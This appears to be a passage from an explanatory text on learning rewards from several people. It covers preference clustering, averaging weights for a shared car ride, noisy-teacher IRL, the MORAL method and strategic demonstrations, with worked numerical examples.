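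1. Assign each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's overall comparisons.
2. Adjust the shared grounding and each group's weights to fit the comparisons better.

Meanwhile, it learns a policy for each group and regularly collects people's feedback on new trajectories these policies produce. Without this feedback, the learned scores may be accurate for the original trajectories but wrong for the ones the robot would choose.

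Choosing the number of groups involves a trade-off, and the result can depend on the formula the analyst uses. More groups describe individuals better, but the groups may become nearly identical. One standard measure divides the average disagreement between people and their groups by the smallest disagreement between any two groups, and lower is better. Suppose that with two groups, people disagree with their group on 5% of comparisons, and the groups disagree with each other on 20%. Adding a third group reduces the first figure to 3%, but two of the groups now disagree on only 3%. The measure rises from 0.25 to 1, so two groups score better. The researchers add 1 to the denominator to give more priority to describing individuals. Their version falls from 0.042 to 0.029, so three groups score better.

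The researchers tested the algorithm on 15 simulated firefighters, who had five different sets of weights among them, and on 28 simulated car users, who had 14. The car users weighed reaching the destination, pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride. The table compares the new algorithm with an earlier version that asks no new questions and with an existing method that the researchers adapted to form groups.

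| Method | Groups of firefighters (true number 5) | Comparisons predicted | Groups of car users (true number 14) | Comparisons predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new questions | 2 | 91.5% | 1 to 5 | 77.1% |
| Existing method | 2 to 4 | 92.2% | 5 to 9 | 89.0% |
| New algorithm | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 4 to 6 | 90.8% |

Four to six groups were thus enough to predict about nine in ten of the car users' comparisons, although there were 14 different sets of weights. Using so few groups is efficient, but anyone whose weights fall between two groups gets a policy meant for somebody else. The meaning of the values was also less certain than the accuracy of the predictions suggests, because the learned score for comfort agreed with people's own judgements of comfort only 75% of the time. A group's weight on "comfort" was therefore partly a weight on something else.

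Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report further problems. Some groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy. Among the firefighters, only 47% of the groups' policies were efficient, meaning that no other policy could do better on one value without doing worse on the other. The researchers also say that practical use would require fewer questions.

The assumption of a shared grounding is the most doubtful part for a study of culture. In their first paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work, and concede that a multicultural society may not agree on such meanings. If two communities understand fairness differently, a method that applies one definition to both will record the disagreement as a difference in weights or as noise.

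### Two passengers in one car

Sorting people into groups helps a robot that serves them one at a time, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do when two people from different groups share a car. Suppose Ana would accept 1 extra minute to avoid a hard brake and Ben would accept 9. If each person's weights must sum to 1, Ana's are 0.5 for a minute and 0.5 for a hard brake, and Ben's are 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.3 for a minute and 0.7 for a hard brake.

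| Route | Minutes | Hard brakes | Cost to Ana | Cost to Ben | Cost with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Middle | 14 | 2 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Slow | 22 | 0 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 6.6 |

Ana alone would take the fast route and Ben alone would take the slow one. Averaging their weights selects the middle route, which is the second choice of both. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because with weighted sums, averaging can never pick a route if there is another route that both passengers prefer.

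However, this result depends on an arbitrary scale. Behaviour doesn't fix the size of anyone's weights, so instead of making Ana's and Ben's weights each sum to 1, we could set the weight of a minute to 1 for both of them. The average trade-off rate is then 5 minutes per hard brake, which favours the slow route. If we instead set the weight of a hard brake to 1, the rate is 1.8 minutes, which favours the fast route. All three calculations fit Ana's and Ben's behaviour equally well. Choosing between them means deciding how much a minute of Ana's time matters compared with a minute of Ben's, which we can't learn by watching them drive.

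### Teachers who almost agree

The problem is easier if people want nearly the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that each person's weights are a shared set of true weights plus random noise. They compare this with the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people have common moral rules in mind but apply them imperfectly, much as fluent speakers make grammatical mistakes.

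Their benchmark is a robot that picks one teacher at random for each attempt and acts as that teacher would. A robot can do as well as this without knowing the teachers' policies. As in the taxi study, matching the average attribute totals is enough. Both Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum entropy IRL do that, so a robot can pool everyone's demonstrations. With 15 attributes, a 5% chance of failure and an allowed error equivalent to 0.1 units of reward per step, the guarantee requires about 400,000 teachers. Noothigattu and colleagues note that an earlier project on ethical dilemmas had data from 1.3 million people.

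Copying a random teacher is close to optimal if the noise is small, but the gap doesn't disappear as more teachers join, since some of them are always acting on distorted weights. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm does better than copying a random teacher, although they had expected that one could close the gap and had spent considerable effort trying to prove it.

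The proof begins with three actions and two attributes that both have a true weight of 1. Action A yields 0.5 of each attribute. B yields 1 of the first but −0.25 of the second, and C is the reverse of B. A is worth 1 and the others 0.75, so A is best. But a teacher whose noisy weights are 1.5 and 0.7 values A at 1.1 and B at 1.325, and so chooses B. We can adjust the −0.25 so that exactly a third of all teachers choose each action. With two more attributes, we can construct different true weights that make B best but still split the teachers into equal thirds. An observer who knows every teacher's choice can't tell which case is real.

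This is a worst case, and the researchers show that, under strict assumptions, a robot can find the best action in single-state problems whenever the data are enough to determine it. The more important assumption is that differences between people are noise. If Ana and Ben are both right about what they want, the robot has no single set of true weights to find. Copying one of them at random gives an average of 16 minutes and 2 hard brakes. The middle route has the same number of hard brakes and takes 2 minutes less, so both passengers would be better off with it on average. But a robot that matches the averages of 16 minutes and 2 hard brakes can never take the middle route, because the only mixture of the three routes with those averages is half fast and half slow.

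### Asking how to combine people

Peschl and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, learn a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations. They keep a probability distribution over the weights for combining these rewards instead of fixing the weights in advance. The robot asks someone to compare pairs of trajectories and uses the answers to update the distribution.

In the shared car, the unknown would be Ana's share of the decision, and each person's weights would still sum to 1. The slow route is best when her share is below 25%, the middle route when it is between 25% and 58%, and the fast route when it is above 58%. If the person answering prefers the middle route to the fast one, Ana's share must be under 58%, allowing for noise in the answer.

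This makes the compromise adjustable and visible, but whoever answers the questions controls it. If Ana answers as she would for herself, the robot will learn to follow only her preferences. The questions need to go to someone with the authority to judge between the passengers, such as the car's operator. The robot then also has to infer what that person considers a fair compromise.

### When a demonstration is also a vote

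In the cooperative game with one person and one robot, the person sometimes acted against their immediate interest to teach the robot. With several people, someone may do the same to mislead it. Suppose the car averages weights that sum to 1, and Ana knows this. While driving alone, she takes a route that saves 3 minutes but has 4 extra hard brakes. By her true weights, this leaves her the equivalent of 1 minute worse off. But the car infers that avoiding a hard brake is worth at most 0.75 minutes to her, and even at 0.75 the new average ranks the fast route above the middle one. Ana then gains the equivalent of 2 minutes on every shared trip, so the first shared trip more than makes up for her loss.

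Ben has the same incentive to exaggerate. If both go to the extreme, so that Ana appears to care only about minutes and Ben only about hard brakes, the average is 0.5 and 0.5. Those are Ana's real weights, so the car drives as it would for Ana alone.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, where a robot first watches several people choose and then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. They point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such games, so strategic behaviour may make people's rewards harder to learn. Demonstrations have an advantage over ballots, because a person who chooses a worse option to mislead the robot has to live with it. Fickinger and colleagues explore how far this discourages people from misleading the robot. The deterrent is strongest when a misleading choice does the person a lot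 of harm and the shared decision matters little. It is weak in Ana's case, because she puts up with one bad drive and benefits from every trip that she and Ben take together.
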